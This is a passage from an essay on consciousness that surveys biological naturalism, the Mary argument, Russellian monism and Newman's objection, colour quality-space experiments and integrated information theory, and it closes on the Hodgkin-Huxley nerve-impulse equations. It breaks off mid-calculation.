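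Seth connects experience to living matter by tracing regulation down to the level of the cell. According to a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels that he cites, some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so a spike can help maintain the cell as well as carry a signal. Cells also continually rebuild their own parts and the membrane around them, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Biologists call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production.

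The *free energy principle*, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to link this self-maintenance to perception:

1. An animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it must usually receive the sensory signals that are typical of those conditions.
2. The less probable a signal *s* is, the greater its *surprisal*, −log *p*(*s*). An animal that stays within its range keeps its average surprisal low.
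3. An animal cannot measure surprisal directly, but its signals and its internal model fix another quantity, the variational free energy *F*, which is never smaller: *F* ≥ −log *p*(*s*).
4. So an animal that keeps *F* low also keeps surprisal low. Under a common simplifying assumption, reducing *F* amounts to reducing prediction error.

Metabolism involves thermodynamic free energy, a different quantity from the free energy in perception. Seth suggests that minimising free energy in metabolism and in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same process, though he notes that researchers still debate what the equivalence means. In support, he cites Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. But that minimum applies to computers as well as cells. Seth warns elsewhere that a useful computational description of the brain doesn't show that the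 brain computes. By the same reasoning, a quantity that appears in descriptions of both metabolism and perception doesn't show that they are one process.

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports Seth's biological approach but thinks it gives prediction too large a role. A male funnel-web spider can sit in his den for years, ambushing prey. If his actions served to reduce surprise, he would stay there and never mate, because no female will come to him. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to cues that other corals also use, and a coral never finds out whether its timing was good. So some successful actions increase surprise, and others have no effect on what the animal senses later. Seth had replied to an earlier version of this objection that organisms must let some things change to keep others the same,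 but reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all behaviour minimises surprise, but a weaker one to the narrower idea that the brain perceives by predicting, which Godfrey-Smith thinks may be true of many animals. His own case for biology is a separate argument. Seth reports that Godfrey-Smith, like Cao, objects to the neuron-replacement argument because silicon parts would make the brain behave differently.

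### Computing in a particular material

Block's 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes a computation's *role*, the abstract pattern of what causes what, from its *realiser*, the mechanism that fills the role. He asks whether consciousness needs a particular kind of realiser, which he calls subcomputational because it lies beneath the computation. He told Carroll that he differs from Seth in thinking that the mechanisms matter but the material doesn't, so a neuron that used other ions in a similar way might do just as well.

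Block's main candidate is electrochemical signalling. He finds it remarkable that brains repeatedly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. His evidence is that comb jellies, sea animals whose nervous system is almost entirely electrical for at least one stage of life, belong to a lineage that never produced complex animals, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems did. Block calls this speculation, and it is weak evidence about experience. At most it suggests that chemical synapses help to build complicated brains, and a functionalist can say that those brains are conscious because of their complicated computation.

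Block also faces the objection that the realisers might themselves be carrying out smaller computations. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* reports his reply that, at some lower level, there must be something that doesn't compute. That is probably right, but it leaves open whether experience depends on anything at that level. Block gives the computational and biological views a probability of 50% each.

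Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between the two. Under their "biological computationalism", brains do compute, but the computation cannot be separated from the tissue. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* gives two properties that they think matter. First, processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, depend on one another so closely that no level runs independently, which saves energy. Second, brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuously varying quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical in fluid. In their talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, they base the case on the brain's limited energy supply, computation within dendrites, and electric fields. These facts are good evidence about how brains compute, but they are not yet evidence that a system that got the same results differently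 would have no experience.

Energy is also central to an argument that Seth takes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A program runs identically on any suitable conventional computer because the hardware constantly corrects small errors to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, which takes energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably cannot do this, so their computations, if they perform any, are probably "mortal", meaning tied to particular hardware. A keynote abstract for the ESPP (2026) conference goes further and treats the brain's energy efficiency as enough to rule out the idea that its processes are independent of their medium.

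The efficiency argument plausibly explains why evolution produced brains that exploit their material. But an inefficient copy of an efficient computation may still be a copy, just as an inefficient calculator still adds. Dependence on a material is also not unique to living things. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure electronic chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

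### Having something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto argue that perception requires a self-maintaining metabolism. On their view, hunger does more than cause an animal to look for food. It matters to the animal, because its body will fail without food. An ordinary robot has no such stake, because engineers build and repair it, and any goals it has are theirs. Bishop and Nasuto object to theories that base consciousness on a system's causal organisation for the same reason, since two systems could share that organisation even if only one of them had to keep itself alive.

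Some proponents of the biological view make the requirement for living tissue precise with the biologist Robert Rosen's notion of *closure to efficient causation*, which means that a living system itself produces everything that makes its parts. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes that make its components, including more enzymes. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that closure, as the theory defines it, is all or nothing, so a machine cannot become partly closed as parts are added one at a time. However, the theorem concerns formal models and cannot show that experience requires closure.

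Bishop and Nasuto's most vivid evidence is a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of agency or understanding. They conclude that living neurons are not enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. But a dish of neurons also lacks a brain's size and organisation, so a functionalist would expect the same result.

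They also cite a 2026 study by Rajan and colleagues on *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that gradually stops contracting when touched repeatedly. It learns by chemically altering its touch receptors, partly with an enzyme that also helps synapses change in animals, and its daughter cells can inherit the change. This shows that a cell with no nervous system can learn. It isn't evidence that *Stentor* has experiences, and engineers can easily program a device to respond less to a repeated signal.

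### Unique to life, and needed for experience

The philosopher Leonard Dung reduces arguments of this kind to two premises, that only living systems can have some feature F and that F is necessary for consciousness. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* collects objections to both.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner doubts the first premise. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, some experimental chips work with continuously varying quantities, and Hinton proposed mortal computation for industry. If a biological naturalist picks a feature like these, a suitably designed machine may soon have it, and if the naturalist keeps switching to whatever machines still lack, the theory only follows the current limits of technology. Schwitzgebel adds that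 robots could maintain and rebuild themselves, and that desktop computers arguably do so already.

Kleiner generalises Putnam's definition of functionalism from machine tables to any formal description. Biological naturalism is then true if no single kind of formal description both applies to everything that can feel pain and determines when it feels pain. This approach avoids the dilemma, but it doesn't identify what living things have instead, and showing that no such description exists would be very difficult.

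The biologist Michael Levin's work gives further reason to doubt the first premise. His group has made small moving assemblies, "xenobots" from frog cells and "anthrobots" from human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place. The cells behave in ways no one would expect from their usual surroundings or evolutionary history. Seth thinks this shows how much living matter can do, though he grants that it has no direct connection to consciousness yet. But Levin has also argued that minds may occur in very unusual bodies, including engineered ones. If familiar cells can acquire unexpected abilities in a new arrangement, it is risky to assume that other materials cannot.

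The second premise faces stronger objections. The philosopher Matthias Michel notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. In binocular rivalry, when a person sees the face shown to one eye and not the house shown to the other, the neurons that respond to each picture are equally alive, so metabolism cannot explain why that person sees the face. A biological naturalist can consistently say that life is a necessary background and that something else makes the difference between seeing and not seeing. But they still need a reason to think that the background is necessary for experience itself, and not just for keeping neurons working.

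Critics overreach if they argue that computers cannot be conscious because computation alone is not enough for consciousness. A computer might also have whatever else is needed. The philosopher Ron Chrisley points out that driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but it doesn't follow that a McLaren cannot win one. Seth agrees that machines might be conscious if they were in some relevant sense alive, and he doesn't think they would have to contain carbon.

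In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists into two groups. One group thinks that computers will never match the broad abilities of a conscious animal, such as a frog, because those abilities depend on something like metabolism. They have to show that some ability is both necessary for consciousness and impossible for ordinary computers. Neither is easy to show, since computers seem capable of the abilities that leading theories emphasise, such as sharing information widely or monitoring oneself.

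Others think that a computer could match the frog and still have no experience. Schwitzgebel raises two problems for this view. Intelligent life elsewhere in the universe has probably evolved in many materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only ours supported consciousness. The view also makes consciousness irrelevant to everything psychologists can observe, since two creatures could learn, talk and plan equally well even if only one were conscious. He doesn't rule out either group's view, but thinks neither group has given the argument its view needs.

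### What evidence would count

Seth proposes a way to measure how far neural activity depends on its material. A high-level description is *informationally closed* if adding lower-level details doesn't improve predictions of what happens next at the high level. Engineers design computers to have this property, so a programmer can predict a program's next step without knowing the exact voltage in each transistor. If patterns of spikes predicted later patterns as well as spikes and chemistry together did, the case for copying a brain in silicon would be considerably stronger. If including chemistry improved the predictions at every level researchers tried, that would support the biological view, at least against the claim that a computer could do what a brain does.

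Anaesthesia offers a more direct test. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, generate electric fields that contribute to conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that produce those fields. His proposal would gain support if drugs with very different chemistry all abolished consciousness in this way, and did so before they altered communication between neurons. But a drug that impairs mitochondria also deprives neurons of energy, so experimenters would have to separate the effects of lost energy from those of disrupted fields.

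Machines could provide evidence for the computational view. Block suggests training an AI system on text with every trace of a first-person point of view removed. If the system developed such a point of view anyway, he would count that as some evidence that very different mechanisms can support experience. He gives much less weight to the first-person remarks of current systems because they learn from vast amounts of human writing about experience.

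None of these tests could settle whether a perfect functional copy would lack experience, because its reports, like Joe's in Chalmers's argument, would be the same either way. Someone could still favour one answer because it is simpler, as Smart did with the identity theory, or because a well-supported theory of consciousness implied it.

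## The view that a physical description leaves experience out

Proponents of the biological view think a computational description of the brain leaves something out, and they expect it to be physical. Other philosophers think that even a complete physical description of the driver, from the pigments in the cones to the muscles that press the brake, would omit what red looks like to the driver. They disagree about why, and about whether the omission shows that experience is not physical.

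### The bat's point of view

Many bats find their way by making high-pitched sounds and listening to the echoes. Nagel accepted that a person can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down all day, but that is only imagining what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. The bat's own experience depends on senses that people do not have.

This would matter little if physics could describe the bat's experience from outside, as it describes lightning. A Martian without eyes could learn what lightning is, because the physical account does not depend on how the flash looks to anyone. Physicists came to understand lightning better by setting aside how it looks. Nagel argued that nobody can do the same with experience, because how things are for the subject is exactly what we want to understand. Smart's example of lightning therefore does not settle the matter, since he attributed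 the look of the flash to the observer's brain, and that look still needs a physical account.

Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false. He compared people now told that mental events are physical to an ancient Greek told that matter is energy. The claim would be true, but the Greek would have no idea how it could be.

### Mary leaves the room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a man called Fred who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time, because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Physiologists find that his eyes separate two bands of red light as sharply as ours separate yellow from blue. Jackson argued that they could learn everything about Fred's cones and brain and still not know what the extra colour looks like. If surgeons then gave other people a visual system like Fred's, those people would say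 they had learned what it looks like.

Jackson's better-known example uses ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying vision through a black-and-white monitor. She knows all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes, including what each brain state does as well as what it is made of. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson's argument is:

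1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about people's colour vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns something about the world and about people's experience of it.
3. So there was information that she lacked.
4. So some information is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson thought this improved on Nagel's argument, since physicalism implies nothing about how far people can extend their imaginations. He also preferred it to the argument that there could be beings physically identical to us with no experience at all, because many people sincerely deny that such beings are possible, while hardly anyone denies that Mary learns something.

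The step from "she learns something" to "there is a non-physical fact" assumes that whatever Mary learns is a fact, and that a fact new to her cannot be a physical fact she already knew in another form. Physicalists have disputed both assumptions.

### An ability, or an old fact in a new form

David Lewis, building on a suggestion by the philosopher Laurence Nemirow, argued that Mary gains the abilities to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it, but learns no new fact. Nobody expects a complete physical description of bicycles to teach its reader to ride one, and physicalism likewise does not imply that Mary's books would have given her these abilities.

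Gaining new abilities explains part of what happens to Mary, but she also seems to learn a truth. She can now think, "So this is what other people have been seeing when they look at tomatoes." Unlike an ability, that thought could be false, for example if she turned out to have unusual eyes, and she can use it as a premise in an argument.

The philosopher Brian Loar accepted that Mary learns a truth but denied that it is about anything non-physical. When she sees red, she acquires a new concept of the experience, which she applies by having the experience and recognising it. This concept and the one she already had from her studies refer to the same brain state, much as "Cary Grant" and "Archie Leach" refer to one man in Papineau's example.

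Max Black's earlier objection to Smart applies here too, because people usually have two concepts of one thing when the thing has two features. Loar replied that Mary's new concept doesn't need an extra feature, since she picks out the state directly. If he is right, Mary could learn something new without learning a further fact, and Jackson's argument fails. But his reply only defends physicalism against Jackson, and gives no reason to think that what Mary recognises is a brain state.

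### Jackson changes his mind

In 1982 Jackson accepted that the qualia Mary discovers have no effects on the physical world. He argued that events in the brain could produce both the hurtfulness of pain and the "ouch", even though it seems obvious that the hurt causes the "ouch". Similarly, in a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves and then the image of John Wayne's head moves, but the projector produces both images and neither affects the other. To the objection that evolution would not have produced useless qualia, he replied that a polar bear's coat is heavy as well as warm, and that the weight comes with the warmth even though it does not help the bear.

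Jackson later gave up this view. If qualia have no effects on the brain, then Mary's new experience does not cause her to say "Oh, so that's red," and the remark is poor evidence that she has discovered anything non-physical. He still had to explain why it seems so obvious that she learns something new about how things are.

In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson attributes the intuition about Mary, which he calls "strong but mistaken", to the unusual way the senses deliver information. We normally work out that an object is the second largest in a room by looking at several objects and comparing them. Colour vision delivers similarly complicated information about how an object relates to light and to other things, but we get it all at once, without working anything out, so it feels like information about a simple, intrinsic quality. Since physics contains no such quality, Mary seems to have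 learned of something beyond physics.

This is a plausible guess about psychology, but not an independent reason to believe the intuition is mistaken. The way vision works might make someone feel sure that red has a simple quality, and they could still be right.

### The explanatory gap

In 1983 the philosopher Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion. Kripke had argued that pain and brain processes cannot be identical because it seems that either could exist without the other, and Levine thought this appearance showed only a gap in our explanations. When we learn that heat is the motion of molecules, we can see why hot things expand and burn us, and we have no further question about why molecular motion is heat. If we learn that pain is a certain brain process, we may be able to see why people in pain pull their hands away, but we still cannot see why that process should feel like pain,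 or like anything.

Levine's explanatory gap is compatible with physicalism. Papineau argues that identities do not need explaining, so there is no gap to close. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes explaining something from making people feel they understand it. A good scientific theory of consciousness might explain it and still leave it seeming mysterious. In other sciences, we can usually check whether a theory explains its subject by what it lets us predict and control, but the two candidates here, that the neural process N is the percept and that N produces it by a basic law, yield the same predictions.

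### Two ways to explain what is missing

Dualists conclude that a physical description omits part of the world. According to *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026), Chalmers, who named the question of how consciousness fits into the world "the hard problem", holds that phenomenal properties exist alongside those that physics recognises. Basic laws of nature would tie them to brain processes. This view takes Mary's discovery at face value, but dualists must either deny that physics is complete or accept something close to Jackson's early view, on which the experience of red does not make the driver brake.

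Russellian monists think experience is left out because the physical description is incomplete. They build on Bertrand Russell's argument in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know about the outside world only by inference from our percepts. If we hear two different notes at once, we can infer that two different stimuli reached the ear, and we can arrange the stimuli in an order that corresponds to pitch, but we cannot infer what they are like in themselves. Russell therefore thought that physics describes only the structure of matter, not its intrinsic nature. Physicists define electric charge, for example, by how charged things attract and repel each other, and do not say what charge is apart from this.

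On this view, Mary's books describe the structure of the process in her brain when she sees red, but they leave out its intrinsic nature, which includes the experience of red. The experience is in the brain and causes the driver to brake, so the view needs no extra forces and conflicts with no physical law. Hamilton argues in *Russell and the Metaphysics of Neutral Monism* that Russell held a neutral view from 1918 onwards, on which the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical. Some of Russell's successors think that even electrons have a trace of experience.

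The view counts as physicalism if "physical" covers whatever rocks and planets are made of, but not if the term covers only what can be expressed in physical theory.

Russellian monism avoids the worst problem for dualism, but nobody has a good account of how the intrinsic natures of billions of particles in the visual cortex would add up to one driver's experience of one red disc. Physicists also cannot test the view because, if it is true, their experiments reveal only structure.

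### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman soon found a flaw in the claim that we know only the structure of matter. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that one system's relation holds between two members exactly when the other's holds between their partners. Suppose Ann and Bob know each other, as do Bob and Cat, Cat and Dan, and Dan and Ann, but no other two people in the group do. Four dots joined in a ring have the same structure, even though people are unlike dots and knowing someone is unlike being joined by a line.

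Now take a traffic light, a teaspoon, the moon and a hat, and consider the claim that *some* relation arranges them in a ring. In set theory a relation between pairs of things is just a set of ordered pairs, so

*R* = {(light, spoon), (spoon, moon), (moon, hat), (hat, light)}

is a relation, and it arranges them in a ring. The claim is true, but it would be true of any four things whatever. Four things form 16 ordered pairs, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 sets of such pairs, which between them give the four things every structure that a two-place relation could give them. Someone who learns only that a ring-forming relation exists learns at most how many things there are. Someone who learns that the ring is one of *acquaintance* learns a lot, but that is no longer pure structure.

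Russell could reply that *R* is an artificial relation, which holds between the light and the spoon only because we listed them. Newman answered with an example of four events named *a*, α, β and γ. The relation "named by letters of different alphabets" joins *a* to each of the others. This relation is more than a list, but the structure it gives the events has nothing to do with how the world works. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that only *important* relations count, and we cannot judge how important relations are if we know nothing else about them.

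Most readers think Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman in April 1928. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed letter. Russell's view of the challenge is therefore disputed.

Newman himself suggested that we know at least one relation directly, which is how close events are to one another in space, time and causation. That makes physics informative again, but physics then includes some knowledge that is not structural, which makes the distinction Russellian monists draw less clear. Other philosophers, such as William Seager, think Newman's objection supports Russellian monism. They argue that if bare structure is nearly empty, the world must have intrinsic natures for the structure to belong to, and experience is the only one we know.

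### Mapping the colours

Nagel hoped for a way of describing experience that even someone who could not have it would understand, and he thought the structure of experience was the part most likely to be describable in this way. Colour scientists have long arranged colours in a *quality space*, in which the distance between two points represents how different the colours look. Red, for example, lies near pink and far from green.

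The usual way to compare two people's spaces assumes that a red patch gives both of them the same experience, which is the point in question. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that does not assume this. The researchers recruited 426 people online with typical colour vision and 257 who described themselves as colour-blind, which the researchers checked with a standard test. Participants rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour with itself, but nobody rated more than 162. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of groups of 128 people and built one space for each group of 128.

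They then removed the colour labels from two groups' spaces and searched for the matching that best preserved distances. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one space and *D*′(*k*, *l*) the distance between *k* and *l* in the other, the method looks for weights Γ that make

Σ [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*k*, *l*)]² Γ(*i*, *k*) Γ(*j*, *l*)

as small as possible, where Γ(*i*, *k*) is the weight on matching *i* with *k* and the sum runs over all the colours. Only afterwards did they restore the labels and count how often a colour's best match was the same colour. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

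| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Matching colours by their relations alone therefore works within each kind of colour vision but hardly at all between the two. A conventional comparison, which keeps the colour labels, would have missed this difference. In one example, the distances between colours in a typical group's space and a colour-blind group's space correlated at 0.66, which suggests broad similarity. The label-free match probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind space.

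The results concern groups, and pooling could hide differences between individuals. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers had people compare 58 colours three at a time and built a separate colour space for each person. These spaces were significantly better than an alternative at predicting judgements the researchers had held back, which suggests that colour spaces differ somewhat from person to person. Ratings might also reflect what people know about colour words, but Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes evidence against a large effect of this kind. Young children and adults gave consistent colour structures, although children's use of colour names changes a great deal as they grow.

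### What the same structure leaves open

Two people whose colour spaces match perfectly could still have different experiences at the same positions. Suppose there were only four hues, arranged in a ring as red, yellow, green and blue, with neighbours one step apart and opposites two. Swapping red and green would leave every distance unchanged. A person whose experiences were swapped would rate the similarity of every pair of colours as others do, and would have learned to call tomatoes "red".

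The real colour space is less regular than a ring of four. If it were as symmetrical, the label-free method would often have matched reds with greens, because the distances would fit equally well either way. The high matching rates therefore count against simple swaps among the colours most people see, at least between groups, but not against the possibility that someone's experiences are all unfamiliar to the rest of us yet stand in the same relations to one another. Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if someone sees red differently, the rest of that person's colours may differ correspondingly, leaving the overall structure unchanged.

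The matched system might also have no experience at all. Kawakita and colleagues report that their method can align the colour structure produced by large language models with that of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see colours. They treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

Mary could have read all 4,371 average ratings in her black-and-white room and learned that red looks more like orange than like blue. She would presumably still have been surprised when she first saw something red. This is the strongest reason to think that quality spaces leave something out, though it depends on the same intuition as Jackson's argument.

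Some researchers nevertheless use these spaces to look for the neural basis of experience. *Neurophenomenal structuralists* expect the structure of colour experience to reappear in the relations among patterns of neural activity. Researchers can measure the structure of experience only through behaviour, such as reports, so *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) sensibly counts a matching neural pattern as a plausible candidate only if it affects that behaviour. Without this restriction, a match would be easy to find given enough neurons, much as Newman's ring was.

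### An experience as a mathematical structure

Unlike these approaches, integrated information theory starts with a single experience and claims that a mathematical structure captures it completely. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the theory's founder, Giulio Tononi, summarises this as "all quality is structure".

The theory begins with properties that every experience supposedly has. For example, an experience exists for its subject, is unified, and is made up of parts that are related to one another. Supporters test such a property by trying to conceive of an experience without it. If they try to imagine one that is not unified, they find they are imagining two. They then translate each property into a requirement on physical causes.

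Consider two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. If we cut the connection from A to B, what B does next no longer depends on A, so the pair had causal powers that its separated parts lack. The theory measures such losses by a quantity φ. If the units had ignored each other, the cut would have changed nothing and φ would be zero. For a larger network, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

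1. Find the set of units that loses most, by this measure, when cut at its weakest point. This set is the physical basis of the experience.
2. For every combination of units within the set, work out which past and future states its present state picks out. Those that do so irreducibly are called *distinctions*.
3. Find the *relations*, which are the overlaps between the causes and effects of different distinctions.
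4. Add up the φ values of all the distinctions and relations to get Φ.

The resulting web of distinctions and relations is called the *Φ-structure*. According to the theory, its shape is the quality of the experience and Φ is the quantity. Because the calculation depends on physical causes and not on the program a system runs, two machines could carry out the same computation and differ in experience.

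A set of *n* units has 2^*n* − 1 combinations, which is about 10^30 for a hundred units, so nobody can calculate the Φ-structure of a human brain. Supporters have made most progress with the experience of space, whose parts people can notice and describe, but they have not worked out a structure for red. Hendren and colleagues acknowledge that introspection cannot break redness into parts, and call the structure they expect to find a placeholder. They propose to use quality spaces to look for it, on the basis that the right structures for red, orange and blue should be alike to the degree that the colours look alike. If they succeed, they will have a physical account of why red looks more like orange than like blue, but Mary could presumably learn that too without knowing what red looks like.

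Hendren and colleagues think that most proposed identities between brain and experience seem arbitrary because they start from physics, and that starting from experience avoids this. That would help if the step from features of experience to causal requirements were compelling, but a sceptic can agree that every experience is unified and still ask why this should require a high φ rather than some other kind of physical unity.

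Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* applies Newman's objection to the theory. The theory's calculations yield a structure but do not specify which felt features the parts of the structure correspond to. If "the experience has this structure" means only that some relation among its felt features has the right form, the claim is true of any experience with enough features. With humans, we can avoid this problem by pointing to the relation we mean, such as felt similarity, but we cannot do so with an animal or machine that does not share our language.

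Kleiner proposes a stricter definition, in which a relation belongs to the structure of experience only if some felt feature survives every change of experience that preserves the relation. This makes the claim informative again, but the test compares changes that preserve a structure, and for a structure with no symmetries the only such change is the trivial one that leaves everything as it is. The definition is therefore weakest for irregular structures, although irregularity is what let Kawakita and colleagues match colours without labels.

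### Denying that anything is left over

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish, and Daniel Dennett before him, deny that a private quality of red remains once we have described everything that seeing red does. People see the traffic light, compare its colour with others, remember it and talk about it. They also judge that their experience has a quality that no description could capture. Illusionists hold that this judgement is false, and that the brain produces it by representing its own activity in a simplified way. Dennett argued that Mary would not be surprised if she really knew everything physical. If someone showed her a blue banana as a trick, she would notice at once, because she would know exactly what effect a yellow one should have on her.

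Their best argument concerns why people believe that a physical description leaves something out. If physics is complete, a full physical account of the brain would explain why people say that red has an indescribable quality, without needing to mention that quality. A belief loses much of its support when we can explain it without supposing that it is true, as belief in ghosts does when we learn how people come to think they have seen one. This counts heavily against dualists who deny that qualia have effects. Russellian monists can reply that the account does mention the quality, but describes it only in structural terms.

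Critics answer that seeming to be in pain is being in pain, so pain cannot be an illusion. An illusionist can say that the "seeming" is only a judgement or a disposition to judge, which a system could have without there being anything it is like to be that system. Many people think this denies the most obvious fact there is. Illusionists would expect that reaction, since they hold that brains convince everyone, illusionists included, that they have experiences. But the reaction would be just as strong if that conviction were true, so it is not evidence for illusionism. Illusionists also have not yet shown in detail how a brain produces the conviction, even for a single colour.

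## What equations and models of neurons capture

Jackson's Mary knows every physical fact about a brain that sees red. Neuroscientists' equations and computer models describe only parts of brains, and each omits most of what those parts do. Some predict measurements so accurately that people conclude the nervous system works the same way as the model. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations are among the most successful in neuroscience, warned readers against that conclusion.

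### The nerve impulse in four equations

In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, the British physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) set out to explain the spike by the movement of ions (charged atoms) through the membrane of a squid nerve fibre. The fibre is about half a millimetre thick, which is wide enough to take an electrode along its inside. There is more potassium inside the fibre and more sodium outside, and at rest the inside is electrically negative. During a spike, sodium ions rush in and briefly make the inside positive. Potassium ions then flow out and restore the resting voltage.

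Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit and wrote the total current through it as

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ *n*⁴ (*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ *m*³*h* (*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ (*V* − *V*ₗ).

*V* is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting voltage. Each of the four terms is a current:

- *C* d*V*/d*t* is the current that changes the charge stored on the membrane, where *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge.
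- *g*ₖ *n*⁴ (*V* − *V*ₖ) is the potassium current. The constant *g*ₖ measures how easily potassium could cross if every path were open, and *n*⁴ is the fraction of that maximum available now. *V*ₖ is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move either way.
- *g*ₙₐ *m*³*h* (*V* − *V*ₙₐ) is the sodium current, with *m*³*h* as the available fraction.
- *g*ₗ (*V* − *V*ₗ) is a small leak of chloride and other ions, which can always cross.

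The quantities *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1, and each changes according to the same kind of equation:

d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *β* *n*.

Here *α* is the rate at which *n* rises towards 1 and *β* the rate at which it falls towards 0. Both depend only on the voltage at that moment:

| | *α* | *β* |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 0.01(*V* + 10) / (e^((*V*+10)/10) − 1) | 0.125 e^(*V*/80) |
| *m* | 0.1(*V* + 25) / (e^((*V*+25)/10) − 1) | 4 e^(*V*/18) |
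| *h* | 0.07 e^(*V*/20) | 1 / (e^((*V*+30)/10) + 1) |

Voltages are in millivolts and rates are per millisecond, at 6.3 °C. In the 1952 paper, *V* is negative when the inside of the fibre is less negative than at rest. Most later textbooks reverse the sign. At rest, where *V* is 0, *n* settles at about 0.32, so *n*⁴ is 0.01 and potassium crosses at 1% of the maximum rate for a given voltage. If *V* suddenly changes to −100, *n* rises towards 0.96 and *n*⁴ towards 0.86.

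The spike arises because the three quantities change at different speeds. Near the resting voltage, *m* adjusts in about a quarter of a millisecond, while *n* takes over 5 milliseconds and *h* over 8. A small disturbance therefore raises *m* first. Sodium flows in, which changes the voltage further and raises *m* more. By the time *h* has fallen and *n* has risen, the voltage has swung by about 100 millivolts. The fall in *h* shuts off the sodium current and the rise in *n* lets potassium out.

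### Fitting the equations and predicting a speed

Hodgkin and Huxley got their numbers using the voltage clamp, an electronic circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. By replacing the sodium in the sea water around the fibre, they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current. At a fixed voltage, *α* and *β* are constant, so the equation for *n* has a simple solution that they could compare with the recordings.

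When Hodgkin and Huxley changed the voltage, the potassium current rose slowly at first and then faster, but when they restored the original voltage, it began to fall at once. A fourth power reproduces this difference, because (1 − e^(−*t*))⁴ rises slowly at first, while e^(−4*t*) falls immediately. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium crosses the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024) explains that the current rises and falls differently because all the particles have to move to open a path, but only one has to move back to close it.

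Hodgkin and Huxley repeated the fitting at about a dozen voltages, plotted the resulting values of *α* and *β*, and chose simple formulas that passed close to the points. They did not derive the formulas from a theory of the membrane.

The clamp experiments did not involve a travelling spike, so the speed of one was a real test. When a spike moves along a fibre at a constant speed *θ*, the membrane current at each point is

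*I* = (*a* / 2*Rθ*²) d²*V*/d*t*²,

where *a* is the fibre's radius and *R* the electrical resistance of the fluid inside it. Hodgkin and Huxley had to guess *θ* and then solve the equations in tiny steps of time. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage ran off towards infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. Only the right guess brought the voltage back to rest after the spike. They found this value in the form of a constant *K* = 2*Rθ*²*C*/*a* = 10.47 per millisecond. Using the radius, resistance and capacity of one particular fibre, they obtained

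*θ* = √(*Ka* / 2*RC*) = √(10,470 × 0.0238 / (2 × 35.4 × 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 1,880 centimetres per second,

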